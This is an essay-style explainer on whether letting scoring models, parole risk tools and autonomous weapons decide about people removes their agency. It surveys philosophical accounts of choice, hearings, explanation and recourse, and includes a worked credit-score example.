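# Does letting a machine decide take away the agency of the person the decision concerns?

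## What does it mean to say that a machine's decision takes away a person's agency?

Banks, employers, prison services and armies now let software make some decisions about individuals. A program may refuse someone a loan, discard a job application or rule out a prisoner's early release, sometimes before any official has looked at the case. Critics complain that the software makes mistakes, that it can reproduce racial bias from the records it uses, and that companies keep its workings secret. They also complain that it takes away people's agency, their capacity to act on their own behalf and have some influence over what happens to them. The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, begin from the claim that automating consequential decisions through opaque models "impedes our agency". The general complaint is that people lose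 the chance to contest, explain or shape the outcome once a machine decides their case. This complaint can apply even when the machine is right, since an applicant who would have defaulted on a loan can still object that nobody heard her.

The *decision subject* is the person a decision is about and who bears its result. The *decider* is the human or machine that settles the individual case. *Delegation* means letting a machine settle individual cases under rules or training that people chose earlier.

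### Three cases

In the loan case, which comes from Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and assuming they will behave as that group has. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors it used and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

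The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that calculating a score that plays such a determining role is already a decision about the person. So the applicant is the decision subject and the scoring model is the decider. The bank employee who sends out the refusal adds little to the decision, and adds nothing in the simplest version of the case, where the bank refuses every applicant who scores below a threshold.

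Calvin Alexander, the prisoner in the parole case, was 70, nearly blind and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges in Louisiana. ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, reported his story with Verite News. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his parole hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible. A computerised scoring system called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, and a 2024 state law lets only prisoners with a low rating plead their case to the parole board. Alexander is the decision subject, and the score is the decider in his case. For a prisoner with a low rating, the decider is still the board, because the rating only makes the prisoner eligible for a hearing. The legislature delegated the decision to the score. One of TIGER's creators told the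 reporters that the tool was meant to help officials choose classes and counselling for prisoners, not to keep them in prison.

The soldier's case involves an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* defines such weapons as ones that, once someone has activated them, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The weapon strikes when information from its sensors matches a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is. Evidence that such weapons have killed soldiers is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that drones Ukrainian forces tested around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers with no human oversight.

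The delegator and the decider are easier to tell apart in a better documented strike. According to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, Russian operators launched drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 without designating a target and with no radio link back. One drone's software then picked what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed, and the explosion killed three people sheltering nearby. In the soldier's case, the software picks a person. He is the decision subject, the weapon is the decider, and the people who launched it are the delegators. He can respond mainly by surrendering. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not put surrendering and wounded fighters at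 significant risk of unlawful attack.

### Whose agency

People who say that machines take away agency often don't specify whose. The abstract of a lecture on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events listing, mentions dignity, moral reasons and democratic values as possible grounds for a "right to a human decision", and traces calls for this right to a worry that machines are eclipsing human agency. That could mean the agency of the person the decision concerns or of the official who used to make it.

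People in Louisiana have made both complaints. Keith Jones, a former parole board member, objected that the score takes away "the authority and the power of the parole board", and asked why the state should have a board at all. His complaint is about the official's agency. Alexander, by contrast, said that people in prison had lost hope of doing anything to reduce their time.

Officials can keep their agency while the people they decide about lose theirs, and the reverse can also happen. For example, a parole board with complete discretion could refuse to hear any prisoner, leaving the prisoners with no agency. If a legislature instead ordered the release of everyone who completes a certain course, the board would lose its discretion and prisoners would gain control over their own release. The ICRC wants states to keep requiring human judgement and control over autonomous weapons, but a commander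 can similarly have tight control of a weapon while the soldier it strikes has no say.

Calling a machine a decider means only that it settles the case, as a coin toss could. Whether the machine is also an agent, with its own aims and reasons, is a separate question.

### Influence, voice, contestation and recourse

Suppose the loan applicant tells a human loan officer that she starts a better-paid job next month. If the officer has the power to approve her for that reason and might do so, she has *influence*, a real chance that what she says or does changes the result. If the officer considers the new job but concludes that the bank's rules still require a refusal, she has had *voice*, which means she put her side to a decision-maker who considered it, whether or not the result changed.

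A person can influence a decision without anyone considering her side, and the reverse is also possible. For example, an applicant who pays off a credit card because she knows her score will rise has influenced the result, but nobody has considered her side.

*Contestation* means demanding that a decision be revoked because it is mistaken or wrong. The applicant contests the refusal if she points out that her file records a debt she never owed and insists that the bank withdraw its decision. *Recourse* means changing one's circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. If an applicant learns that the bank would have approved her with an income $5,000 higher (an example from Huang and Grote), she can take on extra work and apply again.

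Contestation and recourse can both end with the applicant getting the loan. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, someone seeking recourse accepts that she would probably have failed to repay and tries to change that fact along with the decision, while someone contesting the decision maintains that she would have repaid all along.

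The three running cases differ in which of these they leave open. The loan applicant may have recourse even if nobody will listen to her. Alexander has very little, because most of the facts behind his score are in the past: his crimes, his work history, his age at first arrest, and his earlier parole violations. A dead soldier can't contest the strike or do better next time, so any agency he has over the decision must come before it.

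Where the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data-protection law, permits a wholly automated decision with serious effects on someone, that person has the right at least to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, as the CJEU noted in OQ's case. Useful human intervention amounts to *human review*, in which a person with the power to change the machine's decision reconsiders it.

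### Scoring models and language-model deciders

A *scoring model* is a program that turns recorded facts about a person into a number and decides by comparing that number with a threshold. The credit score and the TIGER rating both work this way. Nothing a person says can change the number unless it changes one of the recorded facts. TIGER has no entry for the classes Alexander took in prison, so his rating would have stayed the same however well he argued that they had changed him. Similarly, the soldier's raised hands make a difference only if the designers gave the weapon a way to recognise them.

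A *language-model decider* is an AI system that reads or hears arguments in ordinary language and answers them when it decides. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a service for settling disputes out of court, is close to being one. The system summarises each side's claims, and the parties check the summaries and comment on them. It then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator still reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and makes the final decision. If an institution dropped that review, it would have a language-model decider.

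### The objection in premises

A post on the Blog of the APA (2023), which belongs to the American Philosophical Association, puts the complaint in terms of a loan. An applicant can ask a human adviser for reasons. If the reasons seem poor she can call the decision flawed or biased, to the adviser's face or, more safely, to a supervisor or regulator. A computer system "can only respond to inputs it is designed to process". Set out as an argument, the objection runs:

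1. Meaningful agency over a decision about oneself requires an opportunity to respond that the decider can take up.
2. A machine cannot take up a response.
3. So delegation removes that agency.

Premise 1 depends on an account of why agency over other people's decisions matters, and philosophers offer several. Premise 2 seems plausible when a scoring model decides, but is much more open to dispute when a language model decides.

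To "take up" a response can mean letting it change the result, in which case premise 1 is a claim about influence. It can also mean considering the response properly, whether or not the result changes, in which case premise 1 is about voice. People who raise the objection seldom say which they mean, and in most ordinary cases they don't need to, because a loan officer who listens can usually also be persuaded.

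The argument also has an unstated step, because delegation *removes* agency only if a human decider would have left the person some. Parole in Louisiana provides evidence that human deciders did. In 2021, before the law changed, Alonzo Allen went before the board with the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal history. The prison warden praised his work on his addictions. A board member asked Allen whether the instrument might be wrong about him, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him, and almost four years later ProPublica found him sober and working full time as a truck driver. These two cases do not show how often such pleas succeeded, but they do show that a moderate score did not then rule out release. The new law denied Alexander the kind of hearing Allen had.

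### The futility objection

Not everyone is in Alexander's position as compared with Allen's. In a *futile case*, nothing the decision subject could have said or done would have changed a human decider's result, so putting a machine in the human's place leaves the person's prospects unchanged. The *futility objection* is that a machine cannot take away a chance to affect the result from someone who would not have had one under a human decider.

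Human deciders often produce futile cases. A bank may forbid its loan officers to lend to anyone with an unpaid court judgment, whatever the explanation. An artillery crew shelling a trench from miles away never learns that a man in it wants to surrender. Former members of Louisiana's board told the reporters that some of their colleagues refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. The 2024 law also required a unanimous vote for release, so if Alexander had kept his hearing and one such member had been on his panel, he would have had no chance, however well he spoke.

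A case is not futile just because the prisoner loses after a hearing. ProPublica also followed Ray Soileau, whose mother and local assistant police chief both asked the board to free him. Their testimony helped to sway four of the five members. The fifth thought him a danger to his family, and her vote alone blocked his release. But two defence lawyers said that a prisoner's accomplishments no longer count for anything with the present board, and that they had not won parole for a single client since its new members took their seats. That cannot be true of every hearing, since the board still paroles just over a quarter of eligible prisoners, down from about half. For some prisoners, though, a human hearing may now offer little more than the score does.

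The futility objection is to the general claim that delegating a decision to a machine takes away the agency of whoever the decision concerns. That claim fails if some cases are futile, even if nobody can tell in advance which ones. The objection does not affect cases like Allen's.

One possible reply for defenders of the general claim is that the person was owed the chance whatever would have happened. This measures the loss against what the person had a right to, rather than what they would have had. An applicant the bank would have refused anyway could then still complain that it denied her an opportunity she had a right to.

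Or they can say that the person loses a voice, or something like it, rather than influence. A prisoner with no hope of release might still have put his side to people who considered it, and he loses that chance too when a score replaces them. This reply still compares what the person has with what he would otherwise have had, so it requires a human decider who would actually have listened.

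## What kinds of agency can a person have over a decision that someone else makes?

Nobody thinks that a loan applicant should decide her own application. So when critics say that a machine takes away her agency over the decision, they must mean something less than the power to make it. Philosophers and legal theorists have proposed several kinds of agency that she could have instead. Some require a chance of changing the result, so an applicant with no such chance lacks them whether a human or a machine decides. Other kinds don't require that chance, and a machine could take those away even from an applicant who was certain to be refused.

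### Having the result depend on one's choices

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from the fact that it is often good for a person to have what happens depend on how she responds to a set of alternatives. A diner wants her dinner to depend on what she orders because she is then more likely to get food she likes. This *instrumental* value of choice depends on the circumstances. A diner who is drunk, or who wants to impress her companions with her French, may order badly. In an unfamiliar restaurant, a diner may do better by leaving the order to a friend who knows the food.

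People can also want a choice even when someone else would choose better. Scanlon wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself. She would be more likely to pick something she likes, but a present he chose reflects his feelings about her and the thought he gave it. This is a *representative* reason for wanting a choice, which he called "demonstrative" in 1988 and "representational" in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). Other reasons are *symbolic*. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes, because people their age normally choose their own, and a mother who won't allow it implies that they aren't competent to.

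Having a choice can also be bad for someone. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz makes a mother choose which of her children will live. Scanlon thinks it would have been better for her if someone else had chosen, because then nobody could have taken the result as a sign that she loved one child more.

So far this describes only what people want. It supports a moral complaint because, in Scanlon's view, an institution is legitimate only if it can be justified to each person it affects on grounds that person could not reasonably reject. People can reasonably demand to shape their lives by choosing under fairly good conditions, so they have a complaint against an institution that could easily give them this opportunity but doesn't. The complaint doesn't depend on how much a particular person cares, because moral argument works with rough assumptions about what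 matters to people in general, for example that choosing whom they live with matters a great deal and choosing what other people eat matters much less.

The institution owes people the opportunity, whether or not they use it. Scanlon imagines a gym that is closing down and writes to its members that it will give away anything they haven't collected from their lockers by 1 April. One member means to fetch his tennis racquet and forgets. He never decided to give it up, but the gym may dispose of it because he had a fair chance to keep it. An opportunity is enough only if the person had as much protection as he could reasonably ask for, given what he stood to lose and the burden that more protection would have placed on others.

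By this standard Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner who was denied a parole hearing because of his risk score, did not get much of an opportunity. When he chose to commit his crimes, which a defender of the law could hold against him, the legislature had not yet made hearings depend on the score. The choices he still had after that, such as taking classes in prison, did not affect his score.

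The instrumental reason does not always favour a human decider. An applicant who argues badly or faces a prejudiced loan officer may be more likely to get the loan from a scoring model. She might still want the result to reflect her own account of herself, but for a reason other than the money.

All of these are reasons to want the result to depend on what one does. In a futile case it doesn't, so a machine that ignores the applicant takes away no choice she would otherwise have had. The symbolic reason comes closest to still applying. A Louisiana prisoner whose moderate score bars him from a hearing may take this as a judgement that his word is worth less than other prisoners', even if the board would have refused him anyway. But this stretches Scanlon's idea, since he was writing about having a choice and the prisoner has lost only a hearing.

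### Putting a case to someone who has to answer it

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal theorist Lon Fuller distinguishes ways of settling a matter by how the people affected take part. Citizens take part in an election by voting. The parties to a court case take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, and Fuller thinks this makes the process adjudication. An impartial judge is not enough, because the judge at a livestock show is also impartial but can refuse to hear a farmer's arguments for her cow without failing in his job. A court has to let the parties argue and consider what they say.

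Other kinds of persuasion come with no such assurance. An effective campaigner may affect an election far more through her speeches than through her vote, but only her vote is guaranteed. It is wrong for a judge to sleep through the lawyers' arguments, but not very wrong for a voter to fall asleep during a political broadcast.

Since the parties can take part only by giving reasons, the decision has to be one that reasons could support. If it does not even claim to be rational, Fuller writes, the proceeding becomes "a farce". He does not expect elections to be rational in this way, since the majority gets its way whether or not voters can defend their preferences. Calculating a credit score is not a form of adjudication, even though the score may be rational in the sense that it predicts repayment well, because the applicant has presented no proofs and made no arguments. She has taken no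 more part in the decision than the farmer did in the judging of her cow.

Fuller thought some decisions should not be made this way, because arguing would not be a meaningful way to take part in them. One of his examples is a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and another picture more, so each painting's proper place depends on where all the others go. Neither museum has one separate issue to argue about. Fuller calls such problems *polycentric*, and another of his examples is setting all the wages and prices in an economy. Most problems are polycentric to some degree, so whether a decision suits argument depends on how polycentric it is.

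A bank that lends to everyone above a threshold can consider each applicant separately, so it could hear each applicant's arguments with little difficulty. Hiring for a single vacancy is more polycentric, because the strength of one candidate's case depends on the cases for all the others. On Fuller's account, a rejected job applicant may therefore have lost less agency to the software than a rejected borrower has.

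A person can participate in this way without having a good argument, as long as a good one could persuade the decider. Someone whose case is hopeless because the facts and the law are plainly against her still takes part if the judge listens and would have accepted a better argument. But if her case is hopeless because the judge made up his mind beforehand, she wasn't really participating in this way, so replacing him with a machine doesn't take this kind of participation from her.

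Fuller's essay explains what a hearing is. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the fullest account of why people deserve one in *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (2011). Theorists of the rule of law, including Fuller, have mostly listed formal requirements, such as that laws should be general, public, clear and stable, and should not apply to past conduct. Waldron thinks that people who demand the rule of law usually have procedures such as hearings in mind instead. The detainees at Guantánamo Bay, for example, wanted to answer the evidence against them before a tribunal that had to listen and respond, which clear published rules about detention would not have given them.

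He therefore adds procedural requirements for cases in which a government imposes a penalty, stigma or serious loss. The person should have an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, and a chance to confront witnesses, present evidence and argue about what the law means. The tribunal should give reasons that respond to what she said, and she should have some right of appeal. These requirements fit a state's decision about a prisoner better than a private bank's decision about a loan.

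Waldron grounds them in respect. When officials apply a rule to a person, he argues, they are dealing with someone who, unlike a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, has her own view of what she did and how the rule applies to it. They respect her by paying attention to that view, because doing so treats her as one of the "beings capable of explaining themselves".

Jeremy Waldron objects to definitions of a court that mention only what it produces. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described courts as institutions with authority to determine whether someone has broken a rule. Waldron points out that a secret tribunal that never heard the accused would qualify as a court under that description. The same objection applies to a program that classified every case correctly without hearing from anyone.

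Waldron admits that hearings make it harder for people to plan, because if people can argue about what a rule means, nobody can be quite sure in advance how officials will apply it. A published scoring formula would let anyone work out her result beforehand, but she could not argue with it, so it would increase one kind of agency while reducing another.

On Waldron's account, the value of a hearing does not depend on the person's odds of winning. The tribunal must act on the evidence and arguments it hears, so a show trial doesn't count. But someone whom the evidence plainly condemns still has a voice, even if she has no influence. She can explain herself just as well as someone with a good defence, and the tribunal shows her the same respect by listening to what she says and answering it.

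### Knowing the rules well enough to use them

Fuller and Waldron were writing mainly about courts. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), focuses on algorithms, although her argument covers any institution that people cannot understand. She begins with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. Her real-life example is Washington, D.C., where the city used ratings from a model called IMPACT to help decide which schoolteachers to fire. Teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they couldn't explain.

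In Vredenburgh's terms, Josef K. and the teachers lack *informed self-advocacy*, a group of three abilities. The first is representation, the ability to put one's interests and values to decision-makers, including when they write the rules. The second is agency in a narrow sense, the ability to learn what the rules require and act over time to meet them. The third is accountability, the ability to get mistakes and unfair decisions put right. These abilities support each other, since it makes little sense to spend years qualifying for a job if a mistake could keep someone from getting it and nobody would correct it.

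Vredenburgh thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. The people in charge make the rules, apply them with some discretion, and control things that everyone needs, while the people at the bottom often don't know how the institution works. It is unfair to punish people for breaking rules they can't learn, or to make them compete for benefits under those rules.

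Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation has the same contractualist basis as Scanlon's theory. A right has to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that a right to explanation passes this test and that people need two kinds of explanation. A *normative* explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which helps people challenge a decision or comment on a proposed rule. A *causal* explanation gives the rule and describes what people generally have to do to satisfy it, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay.

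Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need an explanation as well as evidence that something has gone wrong. Behm applied for low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal agency that handles them. If his father had not been a lawyer, Behm would probably have done nothing. Most people who learn that a test or a credit score counted against them can't tell whether it should have, because they don't know what the employer was using it to measure.

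Self-advocacy is about getting results. Vredenburgh accepts that, without an appeals process, an explanation of why an office refused someone benefits cannot overturn the refusal. But a borrower who cannot get a refusal reversed may still use an explanation to qualify next year, or to campaign against the rule behind it. If the bank's employee would have explained the rule and the software does not, she loses those opportunities, even if nothing could have reversed the refusal.

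### Objections to a right to explanation

Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024), and Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation* (2025), think that a right to explanation would be too demanding. As Huang and Grote describe their objection, the right would hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now meet. Karlan and Kugelberg allow that explanations are sometimes useful but conclude that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary by MINT Research, a group with which they are affiliated.

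If they are right about human institutions, delegating a decision to a machine takes an explanation away from people only when the previous decider would have given them one.

Vredenburgh's article came out before both of these, but it contains a reply. She applies the same standard to offices as to algorithms, so an office that leaves people in Josef K.'s position also owes them an explanation. She also thinks many institutions already meet this standard. British guidance on workplace discipline calls for clear rules and records of the reasons for any action. American credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons when they turn someone down.

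She also asks only that institutions describe their rules at a high level and give people access to free experts who can help them use the description. Detailed explanations tailored to each person would cost institutions too much, and simple ones might be useless. In Australia, a government algorithm looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so seasonal workers got debt notices for periods in which they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files. Welfare applicants in Indiana lost expert help when the state automated its process. Before, they could phone a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing. Afterwards, they got notices reading "failure to cooperate" and had nobody to call.

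These answers are good for welfare and credit, where the stakes are high and institutions have explained their decisions before, but they are less conclusive for hiring. Vredenburgh herself does not claim that employers must explain most of their decisions. She is strictest about decisions that impose serious harms or withhold entitlements, where she would forbid systems so opaque that people can't find out how to comply.

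Taylor also objects that asking for someone's reasons means treating them as a rational being like oneself. In a passage quoted on Stephen Downes's website, downes.ca, she compares asking an automated system for its reasons to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on her car. The objection applies to anyone who wants a justification from the program itself. Vredenburgh can avoid it because she wants the explanation from the institution, whose staff chose the rule and can say why.

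Other critics agree that people are often owed explanations but doubt that an interest in self-advocacy is enough to establish a right to them. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that deciders have duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates those duties. Huang and Grote place the philosopher Dishaw in the same group, which looks for a more basic ground than self-advocacy. Dishaw holds that a proper justification must convey the reasons for the particular decision, which a description of the general rules might not do. According to MINT Research's summary of Seth Lazar's paper on democratic duties of explanation, he argues that people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it where necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

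These critics disagree with Vredenburgh most clearly about people who could do nothing with an explanation. If the point of explaining is to help someone advocate for herself, as Vredenburgh holds, her claim to an explanation looks weak when no advocacy could help her, now or later. The critics think the decider owes her consideration whether or not she can use the explanation, which makes her claim as strong as anyone's.

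Vredenburgh's article offers a partial answer. She argues that self-advocacy matters because institutions that people can't avoid are illegitimate and unfair without it, which is close to Lazar's concern. She also presents explanation as one of several rights, including appeal, and traces it partly to the worry about arbitrary decisions that also underlies due process. These points do less to answer Grant and his co-authors, because a person could have every means of advocating for herself and still face a decider who gave her case no proper thought.

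Huang and Grote counter that proposals to replace the right leave out the individual's agency. Taylor would shift attention to the effects of algorithms on society, and others would have independent bodies certify that the models are safe. Either approach might give people better decisions. But if a regulator certified SCHUFA's credit score, for example, OQ would still not know which facts had counted against her.

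### Being able to plan for the next decision

Two more accounts deal specifically with recourse, and neither requires anyone to listen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, in a 2020 paper, define recourse as a "systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies", as *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) quotes them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes recourse in their sense as a "modally robust good", one that a person would still have if circumstances had been somewhat different. An applicant who gets a loan at the second attempt only because the bank happened to change its software did not have recourse, because with the old software she would have been refused again and not known why.

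This matters because people plan. As Huang and Grote summarise the argument, nobody can plan a life successfully unless society is regular enough to predict, clear enough to understand, and open to correction when it goes wrong. A loan is often a step towards something else, such as buying a car to get to a job further away. If the applicant can't tell what would get the loan approved, she can't count on getting the car or the job either. A scoring model with a published threshold may make planning easier for her than a loan officer whose decisions vary from week to week.

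Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien (2022) base recourse on the capability approach, a theory in ethics and economics that judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. It separates what a person achieves, such as having a job or good health, from the range of achievements open to her. On this account, advice after a refusal is valuable if it widens that range. Huang and Grote report two conditions, that the person must be able to act on the advice and that it must offer enough variety to suit people with different amounts of time and money. Telling an applicant to earn $5,000 more gives her a real option if she has free evenings, but may give her none if she spends them looking after a parent. An option has value on this account even if she doesn't take it.

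Neither account includes a say in what the test should be. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* criticizes recourse because it usually begins after someone else has fixed the target, such as credit or admission. One definition in the survey describes recourse as getting the outcome one wants from "a fixed model". An applicant with excellent recourse can learn to pass the bank's test without ever getting to object that the test is bad. Vredenburgh's idea of representation covers that complaint, and so does Waldron's view that people facing a government tribunal should have a right to argue about a rule.

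Recourse concerns later decisions, so an applicant can still have a way to get a better result after a refusal that nobody could have prevented, but an opaque machine can take that away. Alexander and the soldier have little recourse to lose, though a soldier could plan around an autonomous weapon if he knew beforehand what it would recognise as surrender.

### What is left to lose in a futile case

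The table compares the accounts for a person whose response could not have changed the current result. The last column assumes that a human making the decision would have provided the thing in question.

| Account | What the person must be able to do | Must her response be able to change this result? | What a machine could still take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of choice (Scanlon) | Make the result depend on what she chooses | Yes | Nothing, except perhaps her standing as someone worth hearing |
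| Proofs and reasoned arguments (Fuller) | Argue before a decider whom a good argument could move | No, but a good enough argument must be able to | Her part in the process, if the case was futile only because she had no good argument |
| Respect for a point of view (Waldron) | Explain herself to a tribunal that listens and answers | No, but the tribunal must act on evidence and argument | The hearing and the answer |
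| Informed self-advocacy (Vredenburgh) | Understand the rules, follow them, challenge them and comment on them | No, if she can affect a later decision or the rule | An explanation she could use later |
| Planning (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano) | Reverse unfavourable decisions reliably | No, if she can change a later one | A dependable route to a better result |
| Capability (Sullivan and Verreault-Julien) | Choose among real options for doing better | No, if she has options for later | Some or all of those options |

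## What can a person do about a decision that a machine has made?

If a scoring model turns down a borrower, she can try to get the refusal withdrawn, find out what to change before she applies again, or ask for a person to review her case. If these options work well, letting the model decide takes away less of her agency than the objection implies, because she can regain much of it after the decision. In practice they often work badly, partly because the information a lender gives her may help with one option and be useless for another.

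### Defending a model and challenging a decision

Some of the information that lenders publish about their models has little to do with any one applicant. It is meant to show that using the model is acceptable at all, which Huang and Grote call *justification*. Developers usually show that a model is reliable by setting some past cases aside while they build it, then checking how often it gets those cases right. If there are enough of these cases and they resemble the bank's future applicants, the result is a good guide to how often the model will be wrong in use. Checking this takes statistical training, so Huang and Grote leave the work to experts and think the public should get an assurance that competent people have done it.

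Justification has a moral side too. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care might use a model that predicts their medical costs. Even if the predictions are accurate, the model could still be a bad choice, because costs are a poor measure of need.

A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong about a particular person. If it is right 95% of the time, it is wrong about one person in twenty. When that person tells the bank that the model is wrong about her, the model's good record gives the bank a reason to disbelieve her.

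A person can seek recourse or contest the decision, and Huang and Grote point out that these give her different relationships with the institution. A rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have got him an interview, and looks for one, is seeking recourse. He is cooperating with the employer and trusting its advice. Someone who contests a decision opposes the institution, which may prefer not to find the mistake because it could lose trust or face a claim for damages. The burden of proof also shifts, because developers have to show that a model is reliable, but the person contesting a decision has to find the error in it herself.

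Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They use "revoked" loosely, to cover correcting the decision, reconsidering it or running the model again. The person's evidence has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it doesn't have to be strong enough to overturn the decision. So on their definition, a decision can be contestable even if the person who contests it ends up with the same result.

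### A worked example

Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 40 on this formula:

score = 10 × income in units of £10,000 − 15 × missed payments + 2 × years at the same address

Nadia earns £35,000 and has one missed payment on file. Helen earns £10,000 and has three. Each has lived at her address for four years. One missed payment in each woman's file is a mistake, because she paid on time. The table gives the points for each part of the formula.

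| Applicant | Income | Missed payments | Address | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, as recorded | 35 | −15 | 8 | 28 | Refused |
| Nadia, if she earned £12,000 more | 47 | −15 | 8 | 40 | Approved |
| Nadia, with the mistake corrected | 35 | 0 | 8 | 43 | Approved |
| Helen, as recorded | 10 | −45 | 8 | −27 | Refused |
| Helen, with the mistake corrected | 10 | −30 | 8 | −12 | Refused |
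| Helen, if she had no missed payments | 10 | 0 | 8 | 18 | Refused |

The bank writes to Nadia that it would have approved her loan if she had earned £12,000 more. This is true and is good advice for someone who wants to apply again, but the letter doesn't mention the missed payment. Nadia could spend years working towards a better salary when a bank statement would have got her the loan at once.

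Helen can contest her refusal too, and she is right about the mistake. The bank removes the mistaken entry, runs the formula again and still refuses her. She now needs £52,000 more income to be approved instead of £67,000, but neither increase is realistic for someone who earns £10,000. A loan officer who had to follow the same formula would also have refused her, so hers is a futile case. The correction might still help her with another lender that uses the same records.

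### What a counterfactual explanation can reveal

The bank's letter to Nadia is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of how a model's output would have changed if some facts had been different. According to Huang and Grote, this has been the standard way of explaining such decisions in machine learning since Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017. A program usually generates the explanation by searching for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would get approval. The program only has to run the model repeatedly, so the bank doesn't need to understand or publish the model's internal workings.

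Deciding what counts as close is difficult. Nadia would also have got the loan with six more years at her address, or with one fewer missed payment. The formula doesn't determine whether £12,000 is a smaller change than six years. Many counterfactual explanations of the same decision can be true at once, which Huang and Grote call the "Rashomon problem".

To give an applicant recourse, a lender can limit its recommendations to things she is able to change. A search that treats each fact separately may still recommend more than she needs to do, because it may not account for the way a higher income also raises her savings. Karimi and colleagues, whom Huang and Grote cite, therefore propose using a model of how the facts affect each other to calculate which *actions* would be enough.

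A person who wants to contest a decision needs a different kind of explanation. The facts that a lender or employer shouldn't use tend to be ones that people can't easily change, such as race, sex and age, so an explanation that helps someone improve her chances next time will rarely show that the last decision was unlawful. If the institution chooses which explanation to send, it can also pick one that keeps it out of trouble, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". A bank could mislead Nadia even without acting in bad faith, because an automatic search for an explanation could easily pick out her income.

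Huang and Grote consider several ways a decision can be wrong and ask whether an explanation of this kind would expose the error. The case for such explanations is strongest with discrimination. Suppose an applicant called Kenji learns that the employer would have hired him if he had been white, with everything else the same. He can use that to demand a new decision, even if a "smaller" change to his application would also have got him the job. He doesn't have to show that the model treats his whole group badly. A model can perform equally well for every group and still reject a particular person because of his race.

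Finding the right counterfactual can take a lot of searching, though. Suppose a model gives 3 extra points to white candidates and 3 to men, and a Black woman falls 5 points short. She would still have failed as a white woman or a Black man, but she would have passed as a white man. Testing race and sex one at a time would miss this. For *n* facts that an employer must not use, each with one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, or 3 for two facts and 1,023 for ten.

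Even the right explanation may not be enough. Kyle Behm, the applicant whom employers kept rejecting after a personality test, would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that he scored badly because of his bipolar disorder, and that the disorder didn't affect his work, which he could prove with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same test result and explanation might have no such reports.

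A model can also be wrong about someone because a pattern that holds for most people doesn't hold for them. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would have predicted a lower risk if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and too little iron can cause fatigue, so it is reasonable for the model to use his diet. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition, he can use the explanation to argue that the model is wrong about him. Alonzo Allen made the same kind of argument when he agreed with a Louisiana parole board member that the risk instrument might be wrong about him. He could make it without an explanation of the score because the board could ask him about his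 life.

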